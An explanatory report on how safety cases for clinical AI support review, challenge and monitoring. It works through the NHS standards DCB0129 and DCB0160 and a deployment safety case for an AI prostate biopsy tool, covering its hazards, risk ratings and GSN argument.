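# Safety cases for clinical AI in use: how they support outside review, challenge and monitoring

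## What a safety case is and why an approved AI tool may still need one

A safety case sets out the argument and the evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, usually because a regulator expects one. The practice is newer and less consistent in healthcare. England's National Health Service (NHS) asks for safety cases for health IT, such as software for patient records and electronic prescribing. The same rules apply to a hospital that connects an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to those systems, for instance to read scans or biopsy slides.

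*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the usual definition of a safety case to the UK Ministry of Defence. The definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The setting matters most here, because a product can be safe enough in one hospital but not in another.

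### The basic terms, with one example

*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its definitions with an electronic prescribing system. A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient, such as the patient receiving more of a drug than the doctor intended. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood, so the risk here includes the chance that an overdose leaves the patient with a permanent, life-changing incapacity. A risk control is a measure that makes the hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. If a hospital sets the software to block any dose above a ceiling and has a pharmacist check the rest, some overdoses will still get through, because a dose below the ceiling can be too much for a frail patient and a busy pharmacist may miss it. The risk that remains with these controls in place is called the residual risk.

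England's standards let a hospital accept a residual risk if it falls within a level the hospital set beforehand, normally in a risk matrix (a table of likelihood against severity). They also let it accept a risk if no further control is practicable and the clinical benefit outweighs the risk. Habli and colleagues give the example of switching from an old IT system to a new one, when the risk may be high for a while but the new system is worth having.

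Staff keep all of this in a hazard log, the running record of hazards, their causes, controls, ratings and status. A log can be complete without explaining why the controls were thought to be enough. For example, the entry "pharmacist checks dose; risk low" gives a conclusion without the reasoning. That reasoning belongs in the safety argument, which the NHS expects in a summary document called the clinical safety case report. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, compare the safety case to the discussion section of a research paper because it explains what the evidence amounts to and where it is weak.

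### How to read a safety argument

A safety argument has four main parts. Claims are statements that can be true or false. Context specifies what the words in a claim refer to, such as the software version and the wards. A strategy explains how the writer has broken a large claim into smaller ones. Evidence, such as test results, audits and training records, supports the smallest claims.

People can write such an argument in ordinary prose, but many safety engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, or "goals" in GSN, go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles. A diamond under a goal marks an unfinished branch of the argument.

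In 2018, Habli and colleagues drew a small GSN diagram of the argument they found implicit in the English standards. The top rectangle contains the claim that the health IT system is safe to use in a defined care setting. Two attached context notes give the system's specification and a description of the setting. The strategy, placed below the claim, is to argue from the system's clinical risks, and the hazard log is attached to it as context. The strategy leads down to a second claim, that the hospital has accepted and is managing the residual risks from all identified hazards. Further notes define "accepted" and supply the risk matrix. For the prescribing system, the branch on overdoses might run down to a claim that the software blocks tenfold dosing errors, and end in a circle that points to the test record.

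A reader can check such a diagram in both directions. Reading down, they ask why anyone should believe each box and look for the answer on the next level. Reading up, they ask whether the higher claim would follow if all the lower ones were true. The upward reading is easy to skip, but it often reveals more problems. In the 2018 diagram, the lower claim covers only the hazards the team identified, so if the team missed one, the claim could be true and the system still unsafe.

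### What approval leaves open

A regulator approves a medical device for an intended use, based on how the manufacturer designed and tested it. This approval is valuable, but it applies to the product itself, and the effect on patients also depends on how their hospital has installed it.

Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, worked through the difference for the Paige Prostate Suite, an AI tool that reads digitised prostate biopsy slides. (Two of the seven authors worked for Paige, the tool's maker.) The three NHS trusts in the wider study used the same model with the same fixed settings but connected it differently. One linked it directly to the laboratory information management system, the database that ties samples to patients. Another connected it through a specimen-tracking system. The third exported its images daily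 and uploaded them to the cloud. Jia and colleagues warn that someone may match a slide to the wrong patient when pathologists have to move between separate screens. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal this risk, because a correct reading can still end up in the wrong patient's record.

How a tool is used also affects its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Paige's cancer-detection module only for a second read, in which the pathologist reaches a judgement before consulting the AI. The British and European marks also allow a concurrent read, in which the AI output is available during the first look. The pathologist is a rather different safeguard in a concurrent read, because they may see the AI's output before committing to a diagnosis.

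Sample preparation can also affect a tool's performance. Jia and colleagues cite work on another prostate model in which the laboratory's staining protocol affected performance more than the make of scanner did. Staining varies between laboratories, and a manufacturer can test only a limited number of variants.

How staff will use a tool is harder to predict. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Some fluid losses are never entered in the electronic record, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. Safety then depends on a doctor having the time to look and the confidence to disagree. Doctors gain little from the tool if they work out every case independently,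 but they won't catch its errors if they simply follow it. A manufacturer cannot know in advance which of these doctors in a given intensive care unit will do on a busy night.

None of this is unique to AI. Sujan and Habli make a similar point about "smart" infusion pumps, which rely on a digital library of drugs and doses that the hospital's own team develops. Doctors may confuse drug concentrations if the library is non-standard, and the pump's maker can hardly assess the library before the hospital has developed it.

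Hospitals do have other safeguards that may narrow this gap. Laboratories seek accreditation, and most hospitals verify a diagnostic device themselves before they use it. Jia and colleagues also think that the manufacturer had probably already considered the technical failures on their list. Much of what their local analysis added was detail, in the form of more specific causes and more precise descriptions of a hazard that Paige had recorded in general terms. A local analysis is still justified if local details change which controls work, even if the regulator missed no whole class of danger. The three different integrations make it quite believable that they do. Jia and colleagues go further and call for a two-stage regulatory process, with the second stage devoted to the setting where a hospital deploys the tool.

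### Two safety cases and two standards

England's rules already divide the work roughly this way. The manufacturer's safety case covers the product's design and intended use. The deployment safety case covers one product in one organisation's workflow, and that organisation writes or helps to write it. The corresponding clinical risk standards are DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

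DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to run a clinical risk management process proportionate to the product, maintain the safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who leads the risk work. Makers of medical devices must already follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, in the version for developers, states that a device intended for a health IT system must also meet DCB0129.

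DCB0160 places matching duties on the hospital, which needs its own clinical safety officer, hazard log and clinical safety case report. In its guidance for adopters, NHS England tells hospitals to check that the developer has complied with DCB0129, consider how staff will use the technology in practice, assess the clinical risks and plan how to manage risk after deployment, including when they switch the system off.

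The manufacturer's clinical safety case report links the two cases. A deploying organisation has the right to ask for it, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an NHS advice site. The report lists the risks that the manufacturer found, the controls in the product and any "transferred" controls, which the manufacturer relies on the hospital to carry out. Staff training could be one of these. If nobody at the hospital reads the report, a transferred control may not be carried out, with each side assuming that the other is handling it.

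For now, health bodies only have a duty to "have regard to" both standards, although NHS England's guidance labels them "legally required". Parliament has since provided for a stricter duty, "must comply", which took effect in July 2025 and was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. The 2018 versions of the standards do not use these powers, but NHS England expects future versions to do so. It also concedes that the current standards do not adequately address AI. Focus groups that it ran in 2025 named AI governance as a missing area and wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after a system goes live. The public consultation on new versions closed on 11 September 2026, according to the official listing of DCB0160, NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Hospitals have a poor record of holding the documents that the present versions call for.

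### Where the transparency claim comes from

Advocates of safety cases say that the document makes safety work transparent, as well as satisfying a standard. An early and influential statement of this view in healthcare is *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a 2012 report by the Health Foundation, a UK charity. It argues that writing a safety case makes a team spell out assumptions and judgements about acceptable risk that its members had shared but not stated. Other people can then more easily "review the arguments, question the evidence" and say where the approach falls short.

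The Health Foundation's 2012 account treats monitoring differently, as one of the things a safety case must demonstrate. The organisation has to show that it has a process for checking whether the controls keep working. The charity also recognised that safety cases might become a paper exercise, drift away from everyday practice or be produced by the wrong people. Similar concerns remained in 2025, when the methods paper *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* set out to correct confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and the treatment of safety cases as paperwork.

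The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) describes how eight healthcare organisations tried the approach on their own clinical processes. One team, in Bath, used it to organise work on getting medication on time to hospital patients with Parkinson's disease. In 2016, Sujan and colleagues argued that healthcare would do best to treat safety cases more as an "exposition of risk", a frank account of the dangers, than as proof for a regulator. They also noted that in other industries independent assessors examine and challenge the argument, but that the documents are usually confidential. "Transparent" in those industries therefore tends to mean open to an assessor with access, not to the public.

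Habli, Lawton and Porter applied the claim to clinical AI in 2020. They quoted the Health Foundation's passage in full and concluded that safety cases were essential for health-care applications of AI, but they thought most existing safety cases were too static. An AI tool changes how the people around it work, which may invalidate the assumptions in its safety case. They wanted assurance to continue after deployment, using data from real clinical use.

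In 2025, Jia and colleagues linked review, challenge and monitoring. They wrote that safety cases can enhance transparency by "documenting the risk controls implemented (enabling reviews)" and by "critically challenging the reasons behind them", and they called this crucial if organisations are to keep monitoring the system in operation. The safety case was now supposed to make monitoring possible, whereas in 2012 it was supposed to describe it.

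Jia and colleagues make this claim in one sentence and did not test it. They acknowledge that they lacked operational data, and they leave the design of a full monitoring framework to future work. It is also unclear whether the challenge comes from the team as it writes the safety case or from a reader afterwards. The repetition of the claim over the years should add little weight, because Ibrahim Habli of the University of York is an author of the 2016, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2025 papers. He and Sujan wrote in 2021 that industries adopt safety cases largely because the idea seems a good one, and that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. This is partly because the disasters they are meant to prevent are too rare for useful statistics.

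### Transparent about what?

"Transparency" in AI often means an explanation of how a model got from its input to its output. Nobody can fully explain this for many current models, including the deep-learning models that read biopsy slides, and a safety case does not supply that explanation. It sets out why people believe patients will be safe even though the model is opaque, including how the manufacturer tested it, what the pathologist does with the result, and what happens when the software fails. A hospital could have an excellent safety case for a model that no one understands, or no safety case for a simple model that is fully understood.

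Paige's tool can display a tissue map, an overlay that fades out the parts of a slide that the model does not flag as suspicious. Jia and colleagues regard the map as both a form of explanation and a risk control, because it discourages the pathologist from fixing on a single highlighted spot. The map shows which areas the model flagged but little about why. That may be enough for the safety argument if the map helps pathologists catch the model's mistakes, which someone can check.

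Whether safety cases support outside review, challenge and monitoring depends on the answers to three practical questions. For review, can someone who neither built nor installed the tool obtain the safety case and tell from it whether the controls are in place and working? For challenge, does anyone question the written reasons for believing the tool is safe, and do the controls change when a reason turns out to be bad? For monitoring, does the document give the hospital something definite to measure while the tool is in use, so that staff would notice if the argument no longer held?

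## How one hospital's safety case records hazards, controls and reasons

Jia and colleagues wrote their deployment safety case during Articulate Pro, a government-funded study of the Paige Prostate Suite in routine NHS work. Oxford University Hospitals, North Bristol, and University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire took part (University of Oxford, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, 2026). Each trust had connected the tool to its systems differently, so Jia and colleagues illustrate the safety case with one trust, which they do not name. The suite is now part of the diagnostics range of Tempus, a precision-medicine company (MedTech Spectrum, *Tempus Highlights AI's Role in Improving Prostate Biopsy Reporting Accuracy*).

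The suite's detection module labels each digitised slide as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it also marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer and provides the tissue map of suspicious areas. The slide then goes to the grading module, which estimates how much tumour there is and gives it a Gleason score. Pathologists calculate this score by adding the grade of the tumour's most common growth pattern to the highest grade among the remaining patterns, so a report might read 3+4=7. In practice, scores run from 6 to 10, and cancers with higher scores typically grow faster and are more likely to spread. Grading is partly subjective, so two competent pathologists can easily score the same slide differently.

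### From biopsy to report

The team began by mapping how a biopsy becomes a diagnosis. A clinician takes several needle samples from different parts of the prostate. At this hospital the laboratory sets each sample in wax, cuts it at three levels, and puts two levels on one slide and the third on another. Staff then stain and scan the slides, and the tool analyses the ones with the standard stain. The pathologist opens the case and can click an "AI button" to see the results. If the tool detects no suspicious tissue on a slide, the screen shows only a message with that result. The pathologist decides what each sample contains and then combines these findings into one diagnosis for the patient.

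That last step affects most of the risk ratings. The tool judges slides one at a time, but a patient's diagnosis and treatment can depend on several. If the tool misses cancer on one slide but the man's other slides plainly show it, his diagnosis may not change. If it misses the only cancerous slide and the pathologist does too, the hospital may discharge him.

The team also mapped the data's route. This hospital did not want Paige's software to have direct access to patient identities, so its systems remove them before sending a slide for analysis. The laboratory information management system selects slides by their specimen and stain codes, and other software translates messages between that system and Paige's. When the results come back, the hospital has to match them to the patient again. Its own IT specialists developed a tool for this, called contextual launch, which creates a unique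 web link for each patient inside the laboratory system. A pathologist who follows the link from a patient's record should see only that patient's results.

### Searching for hazards with SHARD

With the maps drawn, the team looked for hazards using SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed it from HAZOP, a technique that chemical engineers use to look for dangers in the design of a plant. The analyst takes each flow of information in a system and tries five guidewords on it:

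- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when it should not.
- Early: it arrives too soon.
- Late: it arrives too late.
- Value: it arrives with the wrong content.

Each guideword suggests one or more ways the system might deviate from what its designers intended. For each deviation, the analyst asks whether it has a plausible cause, whether it could contribute to harm, and whether the design already protects against it. If the analyst dismisses a deviation, they record the reason. The analyst works backwards from the system's outputs, so that they can describe an internal fault by the output error it leads to.

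Pumfrey tried SHARD on several industrial systems. In one trial, a team of five studied an aircraft subsystem for two days and got through only seven flows, but they confirmed a suspected hazard that the previous analysis had not described. He acknowledged that the guidewords will suggest some deviations that cannot happen and will almost certainly miss some that can. Because SHARD is predictive, it can give confidence that a system will be safe if people build it as described, but no evidence of how safe the finished system is.

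Jia and colleagues applied the guidewords to the clinical workflow, with "incorrect" in place of "value". Omission gave them a missed cancer and commission a false alarm. "Early" had no practical meaning, since nobody minds an early result. "Incorrect" was the most productive guideword, because the tool can be right about the slide as a whole and wrong about the details. They ended up with eight hazards:

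- H1: the tool misses cancer on a slide.
- H2: the tool flags a benign slide as suspicious.
- H3: the tool correctly flags a slide, but the spot it marks is benign.
- H4: the tool correctly flags a slide, but the tissue map leaves out part of the tumour.
- H5: the tool correctly flags a slide, but the tissue map covers benign tissue as well as the tumour.
- H6: the tool correctly flags a slide, but the tissue map covers only benign tissue.
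- H7: the tool correctly flags a slide, but its Gleason score differs from the reporting pathologist's.
- H8: the output arrives late.

Hazard H3 does not cover the tool marking a cancerous spot that is less aggressive than another part of the slide, because its designers meant it to mark the area most certain to be cancer, not the most aggressive one. A wrong tumour length is not a separate hazard because the tool calculates the length from the tissue map. In H7, the team wrote "discrepant" instead of "wrong" because more than one score may be reasonable and the model learned its grading from human opinions.

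All eight hazards are things the tool might do, and none involves the pathologist's behaviour, such as coming to trust the tool so much that they stop looking properly. Jia and colleagues call this a crucial potential hazard, but they left studying it to future work because the tool was still new to the clinic. They mention one safeguard, that the result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks the button. In a concurrent read, however, the pathologist can click it straight away.

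### Causes, controls and three patients

The team then ran SHARD on the technical workflow to look for causes, with help from the IT manager of a hospital's pathology department. They found three technical failures that could lead to the clinical hazards: the tool might fail to take in, analyse or display a slide; the results might not match the patient; or the slides might come back late. A mismatch can lead to either H1 or H2, since a patient with cancer could receive someone else's clear result, or the other way round. The team did not trace these failures to their root causes. They give the example of a de-identified request that the software translates wrongly, but they did not list every such fault.

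The controls for H1 show the kind of information the log contains. Contextual launch guards against mismatched records. Testing and clinical validation by the manufacturer, Paige, are the main control on the model itself, because Paige fixes each version and hospitals cannot adjust it. Pathologists receive training with examples of how the tool fails, and under the instructions for use, they make the final decision themselves. The last control is immunohistochemistry, an extra staining test that pathologists order when they are unsure about a piece of tissue.

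Jia and colleagues also describe three real patients, all with cancer. In patient A, the tool flagged a benign slide and gave it a Gleason score of 6 (H2), but another sample already showed cancer, so the false alarm did not cause a false diagnosis. In patient B, the tool correctly flagged a slide but marked a benign spot on it (H3). The tissue map covered the actual tumour, which measured 0.6 mm, but also covered some benign tissue (H5). In patient C, the tool scored a slide 4+4=8, whereas the pathologist saw mostly well-formed glands and reported 3+4=7 (H7).

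The paper presents these three cases as a sign that the method is effective. They show that four of the eight hazards occur in practice. But none of the cases is a missed cancer, and three chosen cases can't show how often the hazards occur or which hazards the list leaves out.

### How the team rated the risks

The team made its own scales for probability and severity. Low probability means "unlikely to happen, rare, remote", medium means that something can happen but not frequently, and high means that it is likely or frequent. Negligible severity means slight injury at most. A minor injury is one from which the patient should recover, a moderate one is severe but still allows recovery, and "significant" means death or permanent harm. The risk matrix combines the two scales into an overall rating. (Confusingly, "minor" and "moderate" are also names for overall ratings.)

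| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

The hospital does not have to do anything more about a minor risk. It must either mitigate a moderate risk or show that the benefits outweigh it. It must mitigate any major risk.

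Jia and colleagues use "probability" to mean the likelihood of the hazard itself, before any clinician intervenes, rather than the usual likelihood of harm. For H1, they asked how often the tool misses cancer on a slide. They argue that clinicians are very good at stopping errors before they reach patients, so it is more useful to understand how the tool itself behaves. The ratings take account of the controls within the Paige system but not of the pathologist's judgement.

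This approach is cautious because the tool gets no credit for mistakes that pathologists catch. However, the team did not apply it consistently. They rated the severity of a late result (H8) as negligible because the pathologist can report the case without AI, even though they left the pathologist's intervention out of H8's probability.

H1 is the hazard that the tool misses cancer on a slide. The team judged that this rarely happens, so they rated its probability as low. They rated its severity as significant because, if the patient's whole diagnosis then came out as benign, he could lose the chance of timely treatment. In the risk matrix, low probability and significant severity give a moderate risk.

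The team again rated the probability of a wrongly marked spot (H3) as low. They rated the severity as negligible, reasoning that pathologists rarely rely on the spot alone, although this judgement is open to dispute. The overall risk is minor.

The team rated a discrepant Gleason score (H7) as medium probability and moderate severity, which makes it a moderate risk. A wrong score can lead to too much treatment or too little, so the team had to explain why they did not rate the severity as significant. Their first reason, which seems fair, was that doctors also consider blood tests, the stage of the cancer and other findings, and no single measure decides the treatment. Their second reason was that the grading module receives only slides that the detection module has already flagged, so a missed cancer never reaches it. This is less convincing, because it limits when the tool can produce a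 wrong score but doesn't reduce the harm from one. If the team had rated the severity one level higher, H7 would have been a major risk and the hospital would have had to mitigate it.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk | Compared with the manufacturer's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: missed cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate | Extra control, risk unchanged |
| H2: false alarm | Low | Significant | Moderate | Extra control, risk unchanged |
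| H3: wrong spot marked | Low | Negligible | Minor | Extra control, risk reduced |
| H4: map covers too little | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined hazard |
| H5: map covers too much | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More refined hazard |
| H6: map covers the wrong tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined hazard |
| H7: discrepant Gleason score | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More refined hazard |
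| H8: late output | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

Jia and colleagues concluded that all eight risks were acceptable and that the hospital needed no further controls. Their ratings are qualitative and based on their experience of using the tool, and they had no operational data to check them against. The scales are also coarse. They observed that false alarms were more common than missed cancers, because Paige had designed the tool to miss as little as possible, but the table gives H1 and H2 the same probability.

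It also matters who did the rating. The paper credits Margaret Horton, one of the two authors linked to Paige, with part of the formal analysis. Clare Verrill, another author, led the wider evaluation of the tool. The people who know a product best can often say how it fails, so their involvement probably improved the list of hazards. Their involvement in deciding that the risks are acceptable is less reassuring.

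### What later figures say about the ratings

Some of the missing data appeared a year later in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,613 cases from the three trusts. Pathologists read 1,049 of these with the tool's help. The main comparisons come from two phases, one of second reads, in which the pathologist recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, and one of concurrent reads. The figures are for whole cases, whereas the safety case rates single slides, so they can't be applied directly to its ratings.

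The low probability given to missed cancers looks about right. Across the two phases, the final report recorded either cancer or a small patch of suspicious but inconclusive tissue in 798 cases. The tool flagged nothing in 17 of these, and 15 of the 17 were inconclusive findings, which the developers had not trained the tool to recognise as a separate category. The true number of misses may be higher, because Browning and colleagues compared the tool with the final report, which the pathologist signed after having access to the AI output. A cancer that both of them missed would not show up in that comparison.

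The false alarm rate depends on the denominator, and the team's probability scale does not specify which one to use. The tool flagged at least one slide in 35 of 192 benign cases, or 18%, which is too often to be "rare, remote". Those 35 cases are only 3.5% of all 990 cases in the two phases. The rate per slide is probably lower still, because a case has about nine slides on average and one false flag is enough to count the whole case as a false alarm.

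The probability rating for discrepant Gleason scores (H7) is much harder to defend. Browning and colleagues compared the tool with the unassisted pathologist using Grade Groups, a simplified five-step version of the score. The two agreed in 63.2% of malignant cases at one site and 51.0% at another. Disagreement in more than a third of cases does not fit a medium rating, which means "can happen but not frequently". If the team raised the probability to high and kept the severity the same, the matrix would class H7 as a major risk.

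This is not too alarming, partly because some of the disagreements were between Groups 4 and 5, a distinction that seldom changes the immediate treatment. The tool and the pathologist were more than one group apart in only 7.1% of malignant cases at the first site and 13.3% at the second. Pathologists also disagree with each other. On kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, the tool and the pathologists scored 0.51 and 0.38 at the two sites. Browning and colleagues cite a range of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists. The main problem may be how the team defined the hazard. H7 includes every difference of opinion, most of which are probably harmless. A hazard limited to differences that would change treatment would be rarer and more serious, and the hospital could rate it more sensibly. Browning and colleagues refer readers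 to the safety case for safety considerations but do not revisit its ratings.

Their results also raise a question about immunohistochemistry, which is listed as a control for both H1 and H2. Pathologists at all three sites ordered this test less often once they had the tool. At the first site, the share of cases with a request fell from 38.9% to 24.1%. Browning and colleagues think that pathologists were more certain with the AI's help and count the reduction as a benefit, which it is if the tests were unnecessary. But it also means that using the tool reduces the use of a control against its errors. Jia and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and finding out whether it matters would require reviewing the cases without a test.

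There is less evidence on late or missing output. The researchers excluded 14 of 1,660 cases (0.8%) because of problems with the AI platform. But they did not record technical faults systematically, so this figure doesn't include faults that staff resolved.

### What the manufacturer's log did not contain

A hospital's own analysis is easier to justify if it finds something the manufacturer's did not. Jia and colleagues compared their table with the hazard log Paige compiled during development and submitted to the regulator. Paige's log was far longer because the hospital team concentrated on changes related to the deep-learning models.

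The team split a general entry in Paige's log, for false quantification or grading of cancer, into four more precise hazards, H4 to H7. The first three concern the tissue map, which Paige introduced in the version with British and European marks and is not in the FDA-approved version. H7 comes from using the detection and grading modules together.

The tissue map is also a control because it discourages pathologists from looking only at the marked spot, so the team reduced the risk for H3. However, the map also led to three new entries in the table.

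The remaining difference was contextual launch, which makes it less likely that a pathologist sees the wrong patient's results. The team still left the risks for H1 and H2 unchanged because it judged that this new control roughly offset a new risk. The hospital needed contextual launch only because it had decided to remove patient identities, which created an extra risk of mismatched records.

Jia and colleagues' comparison only partly supports their conclusion that they identified new hazards which developers could not have found. Paige knew that it had added a tissue map and that its two modules worked together, so it could have written H4 to H7 without visiting a hospital. The mismatch after de-identification, however, arose from one hospital's privacy requirement. Paige had most likely already considered mismatched records in general, but finding this cause required following the data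 through that hospital. This finding is the paper's best evidence for doing a local analysis, even though it changed none of the ratings.

### Drawing one hazard as a bow tie

The team used a bow tie diagram because a table lists controls without showing where each one acts. The diagram has the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit the damage once it has happened.

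Jia and colleagues drew a bow tie for H3, the wrongly marked spot. The one cause, on the left, is that the model picks out the wrong area. The consequence, on the right, is that the pathologist fails to detect cancer on the slide. They knew this was possible from Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023), *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis*, an earlier study of the tool without the tissue map. In that study, one pathologist changed a correct answer of "cancer" to "benign" after the tool had marked a benign spot. The manufacturer's testing makes the error less likely. If it still happens, the tissue map should draw the pathologist's eye to the other suspicious areas, training should discourage them from looking only at the marked spot, and the pathologist still makes the decision.

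The diagram makes it easier to see what would have to go wrong, and in what order, before a patient came to harm. It can also reveal an imbalance in the controls. Jia and colleagues advise that if all the controls for a hazard are on the right, the team should look for ways to prevent the hazard. H3 comes close to this. The manufacturer's testing is the only control on the model itself, and the hospital cannot retune the model, so nearly everything the hospital can do comes after the error.

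### The argument from G0 to G9

In the last step, Jia and colleagues turned the analysis into a safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim, G0, is that there are sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the Paige Prostate Suite in the hospital. The context for this claim is the particular hospital and the risk matrix. The strategy is to divide G0 into four claims about the hazards. G1 concerns missed cancers, G2 false alarms, G3 the five hazards in which part of the output is incorrect (H3 to H7), and G4 late output.

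The team then divided these claims by cause, which produced five leaf claims at the bottom of the diagram:

| Leaf claim | What it states | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| G5 | Testing, validation, instructions, training and immunohistochemistry control the model's false negatives | G1 |
| G6 | Contextual launch controls mismatched records | G1 and G2 |
| G7 | By elimination, the corresponding controls deal with the model's false positives | G2 |
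| G8 | Testing, validation, instructions and training control H3 to H7, with the tissue map as an extra control for H3 | G3 |
| G9 | Retries, warnings, error messages and safe software design control failures to process slides | G4 |

G0 holds only if the hospital controls the risk from missed cancers (G1). The team found two causes of missed cancers, so G1 needs both G5, which covers model errors, and G6, which covers mismatched records. G6 also supports G2, since a mismatch can produce a false alarm too. Contextual launch is the only control named in G6, so if it failed, two of the four main branches would lose part of their support. This dependence is hard to spot in the hazard table, where contextual launch is the first item in two long lists.

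Other parts of the diagram are less informative than the table. Claim G8 groups five hazards with different ratings, because their controls are nearly the same. A reader who doubted the controls for discrepant Gleason scores would have to question the whole claim, which also covers wrongly marked spots and three kinds of faulty tissue map.

The biggest gap in the safety case is the missing evidence. All five leaf claims at the bottom of the diagram end in a diamond, which marks an unfinished branch, where the evidence should be. Jia and colleagues call the diagram a snapshot and explain that the evidence should come from the wider evaluation and from the local clinical safety teams. Readers can therefore see why the team thinks each control should work, but they have to trust that it does.

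The hospital could supply some of that evidence for G6 by opening a sample of cases through contextual launch and checking that each result belongs to the right patient. The paper describes how the tool works but reports no such test. For G5, the hospital could use the study by Raciti and colleagues, who ran the detection module on 610 slides prepared at more than 200 institutions. The module correctly flagged 97.4% of the slides with cancer or suspicious tissue and cleared 94.8% of the benign ones. Paige funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the setting was a simulation, but the result is still relevant to how often the model misses cancer. However, the researchers left out slides with serious scanning problems, such as areas out of focus, and an out-of-focus slide is the only example Jia and colleagues give in their table of what could make the model miss a cancer. The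 hospital would still need to find out what the tool does with a blurred slide.

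## What an outside reviewer can see and check

How much an outsider can review depends on who they are. A hospital about to buy an AI tool can obtain a good deal of its safety documentation, but a patient whose biopsy the tool reads can obtain very little unless the manufacturer or the hospital has chosen to publish it.

### Who can obtain which documents

| Reader | What they can obtain | By what right | What they can do if dissatisfied |
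|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying hospital | The manufacturer's clinical safety case report and completed NHS assessment form | DCB0129 and NHS buying rules | Add its own controls, or refuse to buy the tool |
| Clinical safety officer from outside the hospital | Whatever the hospital holds | A contract with the hospital | Refuse to approve the hospital's documents |
| National procurement body | The manufacturer's risk management plan, report and hazard log | A condition of sale | Withhold permission to release the product |
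| Regulator | The manufacturer's risk file and reports of serious incidents | Medical device law | Restrict the device or take it off the market |
| Investigator, such as a coroner | Relevant documents from the manufacturer or hospital | Statutory powers | Publish findings and call for changes |
| Patients and the public | Published documents, and some of what NHS bodies hold | Freedom of information law | Appeal against a refusal |

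Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must "make available" each clinical safety case report to the organisation receiving the product, but a hospital may still have to chase it. According to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a blog post by a clinical safety consultancy, many manufacturers email every new version to their customers. Others leave the hospital to find out about a coming release and ask for the revised report. A hospital that doesn't ask could be relying on a safety case for an earlier version of the software. Safehand wants manufacturers to send the report in good time before each release, or to maintain a link to the latest version.

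The requirement also mentions only the report, not the hazard log or the test results behind it. Writing from the manufacturers' side in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, Whitton (2025) says that hospitals' safety officers often request much more than the report, including sensitive material, and that it is unclear what their contracts entitle them to. She wants contracts to specify what the manufacturer must provide, when, and with what protection. She also thinks a hospital's safety officer should concentrate on local use instead of auditing the manufacturer's whole technical file. That division is sensible, but the hospital still needs some technical detail, because it can't judge whether a test applies to its own slides without knowing which slides the manufacturer used.

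A clinical safety officer from outside the hospital can bring a fresh perspective, although the hospital is still the client. Safehand thinks officers take their approval seriously because they are registered clinicians with something to lose. But Mawson (2026), himself a clinical safety officer, argues in *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives* that tick-box compliance exists among both developers and the organisations that install their products. An officer's signature is therefore only weak evidence that someone examined the reasoning.

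National buyers can see and check more. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to submit the risk management plan and the full hazard log as well as the report. NHS England's Clinical Safety Group must sign off these documents before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". But the group reviews the product, not how each hospital installs it, which remains the hospital's responsibility.

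The regulator and the hospital may be reading different files on the same device. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the risk management file under ISO 14971 is mainly for manufacturers and regulators, whereas the DCB0129 documents are for NHS safety staff. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must report serious incidents to the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), under the agency's *Vigilance reporting requirements*. Because these duties fall on the manufacturer, the MHRA could know a product well without ever seeing a hospital's deployment safety case.

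Investigators can demand the most evidence, but they usually arrive after a patient has been harmed. They can compare what happened with the hazards predicted in the hazard log, if the hospital kept the version current at the time.

### The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria

Hospitals are supposed to use a standard form to check a manufacturer's documents before they buy a product. The form, NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The manufacturer completes the form, updates it for each version of the product, and supplies it on request with the supporting documents. The hospital then assesses the answers, even for a trial. NHS England expects a clinical safety officer or engineer to review the clinical safety section, and a senior figure such as the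 chief clinical information officer to be accountable for it.

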